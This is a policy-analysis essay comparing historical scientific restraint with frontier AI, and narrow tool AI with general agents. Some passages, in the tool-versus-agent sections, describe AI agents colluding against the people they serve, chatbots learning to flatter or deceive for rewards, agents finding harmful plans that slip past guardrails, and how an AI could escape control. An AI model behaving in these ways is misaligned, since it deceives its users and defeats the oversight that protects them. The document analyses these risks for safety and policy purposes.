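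Altman and Brockman came closest to believing that control is impossible in principle. They wrote that even if developers build a perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Yampolskiy makes a similar argument, but he demands a proof of control before anyone builds superintelligence. Altman and Brockman would instead limit how far AI exceeds people and raise the limit as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

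Both companies said there were circumstances in which they would not build it. OpenAI said it would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control over the future. Amodei gave three reasons for opposing a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He added in brackets after the third reason, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

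Taken literally, this promise is stronger than anything in the policy Anthropic adopted in February, because it does not depend on what competitors do. It is also exactly what the proposal to end the race through doubt requires of a developer. But Mowshowitz notes that Amodei does not explain why he thinks safe AI is possible, or why he expects he would notice if it were not.

It is hard to say what evidence could convince him. A failed safety test shows that one method did not work on one model, and a company that believes control is not ready yet will try another. Anthropic could fail any number of such tests without reaching the conclusion that would make it stop. A mathematical proof might be more decisive, but the best-known one applies equally to ordinary software. A more useful promise would name in advance a result that would count as a reason to stop, such as a certain number of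 years without progress on a particular problem.

Amodei also does not say whose belief would matter. The embedded evaluators can check whether Anthropic follows its own rules, but nobody has asked them to decide whether safe AI is possible. That judgment would fall to the company's leaders, who have argued for years that safe AI is possible and now also answer to public shareholders. Employees who stopped believing AI could be controlled before the leaders did would probably have resigned by then.

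## Earlier cases in which scientists came to fear their own work

Scientists have turned against their own research before. Molecular biologists paused some of their experiments in 1974, and since 2024 several researchers who once hoped to build mirror-image organisms have argued that nobody should. But when the original reason for the atomic bomb disappeared, almost everyone working on it stayed, and the American government built the hydrogen bomb against the advice of its own scientific committee. Comparing these cases gives some idea of when scientists' doubts are enough to stop the work.

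### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped and settled in people. Berg could not rule out that they would spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment.

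In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking biologists around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the basic technique a year earlier, also signed. The signatories admitted that nobody had demonstrated a danger and that they were relying on their own judgement.

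As far as anyone knows, university biologists kept to the pause, which lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated danger. Riskier experiments required sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the American research, issued similar rules in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, once the danger looked smaller than Berg's group had feared.

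Scientists gave up little by pausing. No company depended on the technique yet, and since everyone waited, nobody lost a discovery to a rival. The people handling the bacteria also had a personal reason to wait, because they would have been the first infected if any were dangerous. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists the episode among valuable technologies that people slowed out of caution. It is a better precedent for delaying research than for stopping it, because Berg's group believed that safe methods were not ready yet, and preparing them took only a short time.

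Soviet scientists attended the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, the best-known case of scientific restraint. At about the same time, their government was starting a secret programme that used genetic engineering to make biological weapons harder to treat, so the conference did not stop a state that wanted such weapons.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. For example, its proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make the reversed forms of some of these molecules. A mirror organism would be made entirely of the reversed forms.

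In 2019 the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala and three other researchers won $4 million from the American National Science Foundation to work towards creating a mirror cell, a cell built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life (Bhat, 2025, *Scientists Got $4 Million to Build a Doomsday Weapon (And Then Stopped)*). Over months of conversations with other scientists, Adamala became alarmed and stopped the work.

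In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. They wrote that they "were initially skeptical" that the bacteria could be a major danger, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). Several had seen creating mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds, according to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times commentary by scientists who hosted a conference on the subject.

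A mirror bacterium could be dangerous because living things recognise one another by the shapes of their molecules. It would find less to eat than an ordinary bacterium, which might limit its growth. But the viruses and predators that normally control bacteria might not recognise it, and the immune systems of people, animals and crops might respond too weakly. Most antibiotics would probably fail as well. Mirror-image antibiotics would be much easier to make than a mirror bacterium, but would work less well in patients whose immune systems responded weakly.

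Much of this is extrapolation, and nobody could confirm all of it without building a mirror organism. The signatories therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build one. Some of them wrote in Think Global Health that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not be severely dangerous. Yampolskiy demands much the same of AI developers, but the biologists persuaded people who had planned to create mirror life themselves.

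An earlier warning had less effect. Tom Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that scientists first raised the alarm in 1992, yet the European Union, the United States and China later funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019. He knows of no group trying to build a mirror organism now. This is encouraging for the proposal to end the AI race through doubt, but the mirror-life field is small and its goal is so distant that researchers lose little by abandoning it. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that a mirror organism is perhaps 10 to 30 years away.

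Governments and international bodies have begun to act too. The Straits Times commentary lists a warning from the United Nations Secretary-General's scientific advisers in March 2026, a call by UNESCO's bioethics committee for a global moratorium, and an American ban in July on federal funding for creating mirror organisms. There is no binding worldwide ban, and many of the restrictions don't apply to privately funded researchers.

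Researchers who give up mirror organisms can still work on mirror molecules, which are useful because the body breaks them down slowly. One drug built almost entirely from right-handed amino acids already treats dialysis patients. But this safer work also brings a mirror organism closer, and scientists disagree about where to stop. Work on ordinary synthetic cells also brings mirror organisms closer. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota, where Adamala works, reported a cell assembled from non-living chemicals that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations.

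This restraint has not been fully tested, because nobody can build a mirror bacterium yet. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Homeland Security News Wire's summary of a RAND report, says someone might still try because they reject the warnings, think they could control the risks, or expect to get a weapon they could control. It adds that containment might become impossible as soon as someone first succeeds.

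### The atomic bomb after Germany gave up

Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb at Los Alamos joined because they feared Germany would build one first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came with the British team, wanted a bomb only to deter Hitler from using one. He had doubts early on but kept working because he "could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut", as he says in an interview printed in *Joseph Rotblat*.

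*Rotblat Account*, an extract from Rotblat's 1985 essay about leaving the bomb project, describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who headed the project, remarked that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year, Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their own project. He asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, the physicist Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

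Rotblat had asked colleagues why they stayed. Most often, they said they were curious whether the calculations would prove right and wanted to see the test before debating how to use the bomb. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought these groups were a minority even together, and that most scientists were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

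He was recalling conversations from 40 years earlier, and he had reason to see his choice in a good light. But his account fits that of Robert Wilson, who led a research division at Los Alamos and stayed. Wilson said in the 1980 documentary *The Day After Trinity* that he could not understand why he had not walked away when Germany was defeated, and that the idea of leaving had not been in the air.

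Security officers helped keep Rotblat's doubts from spreading. They accused him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviets, and even after he showed that the evidence was false, they forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so colleagues who shared his doubts could learn nothing from his departure. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he could publish his reasons, which gave other employees a chance to learn that someone else shared their doubts.

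Rotblat had learned that the rival was out of the race, but he had not come to believe that nobody could control the bomb. In the formal models, no news favors restraint more than a rival's exit. The project continued because the bomb by then had other intended uses, against Japan and, if Rotblat understood Groves correctly, against the Soviet Union. People who start a race out of fear of one rival can find new reasons to finish it.

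In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, a danger the bomb's builders could not have escaped. Hans Bethe's calculations indicated that an explosion could not do this, and the work continued. AI developers have no comparable calculation that could settle whether they will keep control of their systems.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, then asked its advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super". This bomb uses an atomic explosion to ignite deuterium, a form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap, and a builder can keep adding more, so the only limit on the size of the explosion is what an aircraft or ship can carry.

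The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by former Los Alamos director J. Robert Oppenheimer, estimated in its 30 October report that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. None of the eight members present supported such an effort. They thought the bomb would have no peaceful use and that using it would mean killing civilians in vast numbers.

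They disagreed about what to promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unqualified commitment never to build the hydrogen bomb. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted the commitment to depend on the Soviet government's response to a proposal that both sides renounce the weapon. In the formal models' terms, the majority would have held back whatever the rival did, while Fermi and Rabi treated the decision as an assurance game.

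The committee answered the argument that the United States needed the Super because the Soviets might build one. The six wrote that American work on the weapon would not deter the Soviets from building their own, and that if the Soviets used it, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi thought other countries could probably detect a test even without inspectors. The committee also recommended substitutes, including more material for ordinary atomic bombs, smaller weapons for the battlefield, and "boosters", in which a small amount of fusion strengthens an atomic explosion.

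But the scientists could only advise. The Atomic Energy Commission reported that it, too, could not finally settle the question, in a memorandum printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. President Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. York (1975) recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that a Communist coup in Czechoslovakia, the Soviet blockade of Berlin and the Communist advance in China, among other events, had alarmed Washington in the two years before.

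The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviets tested a smaller weapon that used fusion in 1953 and a full-scale hydrogen bomb in 1955. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or weakness and carried on. Herbert York, who had directed one of the American weapons laboratories, thought the United States could still have waited safely. Both may be right, because the American stock of atomic bombs would have given the country time to catch up if the Soviets had moved ahead. A government that expects superintelligence to give its rival an immediate and decisive advantage would not think it had time to catch up.

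The scientists' opposition also weakened. Fermi and Bethe, who had opposed the bomb, worked on it after Truman's decision. In 1951 Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design, which Oppenheimer later described as "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". Some of the earlier resistance evidently came from doubt that the weapon would work well. An elegant method of control might similarly win over AI researchers who object because control is not ready yet, perhaps before anyone had shown that the method was reliable.

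Oppenheimer's advice contributed to the loss of his security clearance in 1954. At a security hearing that year, a lawyer asked him whether he had opposed only a crash programme, and he conceded that the majority statement "opposed the program", according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*.

### What went with restraint

| | Recombinant DNA | Mirror life | Atomic bomb after 1944 | Hydrogen bomb | Frontier AI |
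|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could carry on | Many laboratories | A few laboratories, none of them able to yet | One project | Two governments | A handful of companies and perhaps two governments |
| Profit for the builders | Little at first | Little | Little | Little | Very large |
| Danger to the builders | Direct | Direct | Slight | Mainly through war | Direct, if control fails |
| Agreement that the danger was real | Broad, though not complete | Broad | Broad about the bomb's power | Complete on the committee, but not beyond it | Disputed |
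| Safer substitute | Weakened bacteria | Mirror molecules | None for the same military purpose | More and better atomic bombs | Narrow tools, for some purposes |
| State that wanted the result | The Soviet Union, in secret | None known | The United States | Both superpowers | The United States, and perhaps China |
| Result | A short pause, then work with precautions | No known attempt to build it | Work continued | Both superpowers built it | Undecided |

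Having few competitors did not ensure restraint. At most two governments could have built a hydrogen bomb in the early 1950s, and both did, whereas dozens of laboratories kept to the pause in 1974. Agreement among the experts closest to the work did not ensure restraint either, since the United States built the hydrogen bomb after Oppenheimer's committee had advised against it. Money can't explain the nuclear cases, because few of the scientists stood to make any.

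State demand is the explanation that best fits the outcomes. Wherever a government badly wanted the result, the work went ahead, including in the Soviet Union while biologists elsewhere were restraining themselves. The biological cases also differ from the nuclear ones in the danger to the builders, because a biologist working with a dangerous microbe might be its first victim, while a government with a bomb expects to use it against others.

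However, four cases are too few to tell these explanations apart. The two biological cases involved direct danger to the builders and little or no military demand, while the reverse was true of the two nuclear cases, so any of several differences could have mattered. The cases are also famous, and were picked partly because something dramatic happened. Recombinant DNA turned out to be safer than Berg feared, and the mirror-life case is not over. None of the four involved a system that could bring its owner a large private profit but might also destroy that owner.

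### Technologies that people resisted

A wider search turned up more examples of restraint, including some where the stakes were large. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not fall directly on them. Its list, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, includes three that the group has investigated:

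| Technology | Estimated value given up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local protests grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the case of COVID-19 | Ethics boards are held responsible for harm to volunteers more than for harm from delay |

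The estimates are rough, but they suggest that a technology is not inevitable just because it would be valuable. Grace makes the same point with a longer list of technologies that includes human cloning and the genetic modification of people. She adds that valuable technologies can also go undeveloped when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

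These examples support the proposal to end the AI race less than they seem to. In the three investigated cases, the restraint came largely from protesters, ethics boards and other critics, rather than from would-be builders who had come to doubt their own work. Money is also a weaker motive when no single builder can collect the reward. A cooler climate would benefit much of the world, but AI companies sell their product directly, and Amodei expects revenues in the trillions. Restraint by one AI developer also protects nobody from a rival's uncontrollable AI, whereas a country that gives up nuclear power avoids most of the danger it feared even if another country keeps its reactors.

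The list also contains only apparent successes, and AI Impacts has not investigated most of its other entries, so the list can't be used to estimate how often restraint fails. On the other hand, an abandoned technology leaves fewer traces than a finished one, so some successes may have gone unrecorded.

Grace's best argument for relying on belief concerns technologies that nobody wants. People all over the world avoid eating sand without a treaty because they understand they would gain nothing from it. She argues that if an uncontrollable superintelligence would destroy whoever built it, it is equally worthless, and no deep economic force pushes anyone to build it. Someone might still build it by mistake. Developers disagree about whether they could control superintelligence, and they cannot safely find out by trying, whereas anyone can easily discover that sand is bad to eat.

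### What AI shares with each case

AI is most like recombinant DNA in how its researchers talk about the danger. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", like those of Berg's letter, included leading builders of the technology, and most of them also believe safe methods are not ready. But Berg's colleagues needed months to prepare precautions they could already describe, whereas no AI developer can say how long the research on control will take, and a company that delays loses customers.

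AI and mirror life both carry the risk of a single irreversible mistake, and in both fields a range of safer work may also bring the danger closer. The biologists had an easier task because they spoke up at least a decade before anyone could build the organism, when hardly anyone's income depended on it. AI developers are already selling earlier versions of the systems they fear. Amodei has warned that powerful AI could considerably shorten the time needed to create a mirror bacterium, according to The Straits Times commentary.

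Like frontier AI developers today, the atomic bomb project employed many capable people who joined partly to keep someone worse from winning, and who found the work fascinating. If the leading American companies reached an agreement with China, the threat of a worse rival would be a much weaker reason to continue, but curiosity, careers and the hope of great benefits would still give people reasons to do so.

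The hydrogen bomb is the closest parallel to an AI race between states. Teller wrote to Fermi in 1945 that if the weapon was possible, nobody could prevent it, only delay it by some years. Altman gave Musk nearly the same reason for founding OpenAI. AI should be easier to restrain in one respect, because a government can control its hydrogen bombs but might not be able to control a superintelligence. However, AI development is easier to hide. The committee thought that nobody could be sure a hydrogen bomb would work without exploding one, which other countries would probably notice. A developer can train and test an AI system indoors. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful, because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That may be true of a secret state project, but the companies now closest to superintelligence train their most advanced models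 in the same data centres as the products they sell.

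## Whether effort would move from general agents to narrow tools

Biologists who gave up on mirror organisms could go on working with mirror molecules. Similarly, AI developers who lose faith in control could build a kind of AI that they still expect to control, instead of stopping, slowing down or doing safety research. They would give up much less this way than by abandoning AI altogether. Their choice would depend on how much of what they want from general agents they could get from the safer systems.

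Some of the safer systems that researchers have proposed are general. A program that estimates how likely any statement is to be true, for example, can be general without pursuing a goal. A narrow system can still pursue one, as a chess program does when it plays to win. Developers give up different things depending on whether they remove breadth or goals.

### What each proposal leaves out

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark defines tool AI by the result he wants, as AI "that we can control" and that helps people achieve specific goals. This definition excludes no particular design, so AGI will qualify once somebody knows how to control it. Self-driving cars qualify, and so does today's military AI, because commanders do not want to lose control of their weapons.

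Since the definition doesn't tell developers what to build, a regulator would have to decide what counts as control. Tegmark wants numbers like those for other dangerous machines. He puts the risk of failure below one in a million per hour for jet engines, and the risk of a meltdown below one in a million per year for reactors. A developer would need a similar figure for an AGI before deploying it, and perhaps before building it. Tegmark expects this requirement to draw companies into research on control, because whoever succeeded could sell AGI at a great profit.

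In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his online essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre classifies AI systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is highly capable at one game. Aguirre would let developers build all of these. He wants more care with systems that combine two of the properties, and he would forbid any system with high levels of all three until someone can guarantee it is secure.

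An AI would need autonomy, intelligence and generality to escape control. An AI that lacks autonomy waits for a person to act, people can outwit one that lacks intelligence, and one that lacks generality is missing some of the necessary skills. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, suggests choosing a narrow AI's field so that the AI learns nothing about persuasion or hacking. The AI could then be superhuman at its job but unable to escape by itself, though it might get help from other AIs or find a way to build a more capable successor.

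Aguirre defines a guarantee as a probability of failure together with a reason to believe the figure. He hopes that developers will eventually prove mathematically that people can always shut a system down, but at present they can prove such things only for short programs and simple properties. He would also let developers connect several limited systems into a composite that is highly general and highly capable, as long as people can follow what the parts are doing. But if the connecting software let the parts act on one another's output without waiting for a person, the composite would have the autonomy that each part lacked.

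The engineer Eric Drexler proposed something similar on a larger scale, which he calls comprehensive AI services, in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. Many AI systems would each do a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. Some would develop new services, so the whole collection could eventually do anything a superintelligence could. No single agent would have goals that persist from one job to the next. A translation system, for example, would stop when it finished its document, so it would have no use for money or power later.

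This arrangement is safe only if the services do not work together against the people they serve. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that AI agents may collude when this helps them reach their goals, and that copies of one system are especially likely to collude because they share goals. Drexler's services would be safer if they came from different developers and had different training. Much of that protection would be lost if two or three companies' models provided most of the services.

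### A predictor without goals

Bengio's proposal, the Scientist AI, is the most technically developed of the four. He and his colleagues think an AI agent can be dangerous only if it has intelligence, goals and the ability to affect the world. They want to keep the intelligence, remove the goals, and restrict the system's actions to reporting probabilities.

1. Software labels the training data so that what people say is separate from what is true. A web page that says the Earth is flat becomes a record that someone made this claim. Only things like measurements, proofs and the output of programs count as facts.
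2. The model learns to explain the records. It considers whether the Earth really is flat, and finds that a group of people with a false belief explains the data better.
3. A user asks how likely a statement is to be true. The model estimates the probability that follows from its data and its starting assumptions. Since only one answer is correct, the model has no freedom to choose an answer for its effects.
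4. Nobody rewards or penalises the model for what happens after it answers. Ordinary chatbots earn rewards for pleasing people, which can teach them to flatter or deceive.
5. A guardrail compares the chance of harm if the system answers with the chance if it stays silent, and withholds the answer if the difference is too large.

The guardrail measures this difference in log-odds. Suppose the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000 if the system stays silent and 1 in 100 if it answers. Answering raises the odds about tenfold, a difference of 2.3 in natural log-odds, so the system stays silent if its developers have set the limit at 2.

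*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives a formal argument that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To get past the guardrail and cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Few of the predictors that training could produce would do this, and no reward pushes training towards them. In a much simplified case, if a catastrophe required 20 particular errors, each with an independent one-in-ten chance, the probability of all 20 would be 1 in 10²⁰.

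The errors might not be independent, and a disaster could then be far more likely. Bengio and colleagues assume that any link between what training favours and what is dangerous is accidental. They describe what the data-labelling software must achieve but give no finished method for achieving it. Their argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger agents that someone might build around the predictor. LawZero, Bengio's non-profit laboratory, describes the argument in its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says the paper proposes experiments to test them.

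Such a predictor would be easy to turn into an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that a user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal and have another program carry out the answers. By 2026 Bengio was planning a careful version of this himself. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded that April, he said people were demanding and building agents with goals, so his next step after the guardrail would be an agentic Scientist AI. It would use the predictor to estimate how likely each action was to achieve the user's goal safely.

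He thinks it is dangerous to train an agent and its guardrail separately, because a clever agent could learn to find harmful plans that the guardrail wrongly approves. He would therefore build the agent from the predictor and have the predictor estimate how reliable each answer is, so that it can reject questions it cannot answer reliably. If this works, developers could build agents and still control them. But even the best-known advocate of AI without goals expects that it will not satisfy customers.

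### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, predicted this pressure in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He was answering Holden Karnofsky, who apparently introduced the term "tool AI" in 2011 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy. Karnofsky described a tool as software that works out the best action and displays it, as Google Maps displays a route, whereas an agent goes on to take the action. Branwen argues that agents will beat tools at getting things done and at learning.

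A tool has to wait for a person, and as the tool improves, the waiting takes up a larger share of the total time. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, even infinitely fast software can only double the firm's speed. A competitor that removes the supervisor will be much faster. People may also make the results worse. In chess contests that paired people with programs, the human players at first improved the programs' choices, but from about 2007 the humans' mistakes increasingly decided the games.

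Agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. An agent can look for the most informative data, run an experiment to decide between two explanations, or spend longer on a hard problem. Branwen adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always act as a tool by declining to take actions of its own.

*Tools want to become agents* gives another reason. If someone asks a powerful tool for the best plan, the plan should make good use of everything that person owns, including the tool, so the most effective advice may be to let the tool act.

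The proof assumes that an agent stops when it should, so a developer who doubts that agents can be controlled can't treat their extra abilities as pure gain. Branwen accepts that regulation or fear of very bad outcomes could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, although he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. Advocates of tools face a harder problem in persuading customers. Today's agents usually do what customers ask, so customers have little reason to accept a weaker product because a later agent might escape.

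Some defenders of tools reply that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a fixed body of data, with agency as a fairly thin layer on top. Developers could then keep improving the predictor without adding that layer. But anyone who obtained the predictor could easily add it. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* replies that safe general agents have the same problem, because anyone who could build one could probably use the same methods to build an unsafe one. It also quotes Drexler as saying he takes the importance of worries about agents for granted.

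Branwen's argument is weaker against narrow systems than against passive ones, because Aguirre's rule allows a self-driving car to steer without waiting for a person's approval. The disadvantage of narrow systems is that somebody must collect data and expertise for each one. *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon* (Bryan, 2025) says that traditional machine-learning models spread slowly because they required highly specialised skills, data and training. A general model spares its users much of that work.

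### Finding a drug with a tool or an agent

Suppose a company wants a drug that blocks a certain protein. It knows the order of the protein's amino acids, but the drug has to fit the protein's three-dimensional shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape in minutes or hours. It first looks up related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch when the protein folds. The model combines these clues with patterns from known structures to estimate where the atoms are, and it estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is. DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins by 2022, and a 2024 version also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible drugs. AlphaFold does not choose which protein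 to study, order chemicals or decide what to try when a drug fails.

A general agent might do all of that, with AlphaFold as one of its tools. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research-funding agency ARIA, describes systems that form hypotheses, design experiments, run them in automated laboratories and use the results to start the cycle again. People call these agents AI scientists, a name easily confused with Bengio's Scientist AI, whose predictor takes no actions.

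Suppose, to use invented but plausible numbers, that a drug takes twelve years, with four spent on discovery and laboratory work and eight on human trials and approval. If tools like AlphaFold halve the first stage, the drug arrives after ten years, compared with about eight if an agent reduces that stage to almost nothing. Neither does much to shorten the trials, because doctors have to wait to see what happens to patients. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes much the same point about vaccines, where trials and production may take longer than finding a candidate. Branwen's point about slow steps therefore favours tools here, because an agent can't remove the slowest step.

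The company would still pay to save the two years, because at a discount rate of 10%, the same income is worth 21% more if it arrives two years earlier. It might gain even more by choosing better candidates, because about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. But choosing candidates is mainly prediction, which a tool can do. One of Branwen's own examples of a tool is a model that sorts chemicals into useful and useless drugs, while doctors run the trials.

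Even a drug company that wants an agent needs only one that knows chemistry and biology, not one that can also write software and negotiate contracts. It might still buy a general agent, because the developer can spread the cost of training over customers in every industry, while drug companies would have to pay for a specialised agent among themselves. If developers stopped offering general agents, or the law made them expensive, drug companies could probably afford specialised ones. In January 2024 Eli Lilly and Novartis agreed to pay Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of DeepMind that designs drugs with AI, $82.5 million upfront and up to nearly $3 billion more if the work succeeded.

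### How much value tools could supply

Tegmark thinks tools can do almost everything people are now excited about using AI for, and that AGI would add little at present. Aguirre concedes that a cure for every disease would take longer without AGI, and calls this a real loss. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), a RAND report, estimates a much larger loss by comparing two simulated economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only makes human workers and researchers more productive. In Agent World, it can replace them, and people can copy it as often as they like. Agent World grows faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year (median 2.6), and by 2045 its economy is at least three times as large as Tool World's.

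Tool World grows on average only 0.2 points a year faster than the baseline, so by this measure tools provide about a twentieth of the extra growth that agents would. In the earlier worked example, winning the race was worth 10 and narrow tools were worth 5, which let two developers hold back together even if they put the chance of control at 95%. If tools were instead worth a twentieth of the prize, or 0.5, the developers would hold back together only if they put that chance below about 91.4%. The threshold without any tools was 90.9%, so such tools would hardly help.

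As the report says, much of the gap follows from Sytsma's assumptions that human population growth limits Tool World but not Agent World, and that everyone in Agent World has already solved alignment. Tool World still grew faster in about 2% of the simulations, when agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

A developer who doubts that general agents can be controlled would have to discount Agent World heavily. Suppose Agent World would produce three times as much as Tool World in 2045 if control succeeded, and nothing if it failed. Someone who cared only about expected output that year would then prefer tools if the chance of control were below one in three. Anyone who also wanted to avoid human extinction for other reasons would prefer tools even at a much higher chance of control.

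### What developers want from general agents

| Motive | Could narrow tools satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Curing diseases | Largely, but probably more slowly |
| Profit in one field | Yes, if the field has good data and customers who will pay |
| Replacing most human labour | No single tool could, though Drexler's services together might |
| Military advantage | Partly: better weapons and intelligence, but probably not a decisive lead |
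| Scientific ambition | Yes for understanding nature, hardly for creating a general intelligence |
| Keeping a worse rival from winning | Only if the rival also turns to tools |

Companies mention the motives in the upper rows most readily in public, but those motives cannot explain the amounts of money at stake. Amodei's estimate of trillions of dollars a year makes sense only if AI does a large part of all paid work. Investors who bought shares on that expectation would not be satisfied with a successful drug business.

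Militaries could do a lot with narrow systems. Branwen notes that the US Air Force has had great difficulty hiring enough pilots to oversee its drones, which gives it a reason to make the drones more autonomous. A drone that flies itself can still be a narrow system. But a government that wants a decisive advantage over its rivals would need general agents or something like Drexler's full collection of services.

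Google DeepMind's experience suggests that success with narrow tools will not by itself draw developers away from general agents. AlphaFold is perhaps the most admired narrow tool in science, and it earned Demis Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It also gave the company a route into the drug business, yet the company went on competing to build general agents. This evidence is only partial, because Hassabis had not given up on controlling such agents and might choose differently if he did.

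### Where the effort has gone

Bengio is the clearest example of someone who changed direction out of fear. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he describes realising after ChatGPT appeared that AI was advancing much faster than he and his colleagues had expected. He launched LawZero in June 2025 with 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). He did not conclude that control was impossible, and by January 2026 his research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin", Goldman (2026) reported in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix for AI’s biggest risks*. He was also a professor, so he had no frontier company to give up.

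In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia also donated computing resources to LawZero, and in September Canada and Germany promised support for a larger research team, a Berlin office and dedicated computing power in Canada. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* puts the support at 300 million Canadian dollars, while LawZero's own announcement, LawZero (2026), says "up to" that amount. The full amount is a little over 200 million US dollars, less than half a percent of what Anthropic raised when it went public.

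Not all of this money supports an alternative to agents. LawZero's first product is meant to be a guardrail for other companies' agents, and a good guardrail would make those agents easier to sell. Safety was also not the governments' only motive, since ministers from both countries spoke of technological sovereignty too. And the Scientist AI would be large and expensive. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, and that he hopes to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at frontier scale. Wiblin (2026), who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, reports that critics fear the Scientist AI will come too late because frontier models are advancing so fast and cost so much to match.

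Some effort is moving the other way, from science towards self-improving agents. In August 2026 the Canadian start-up Transformer Lab launched Primus, an autonomous AI scientist that reads the literature, forms a theory, tests it in digital experiments and writes a paper. According to Hemmadi (2026), the company is applying Primus to machine learning first, so it can use the results to improve Primus, and plans to apply it to other sciences later. Its better-funded competitors are also trying to build systems that improve themselves.

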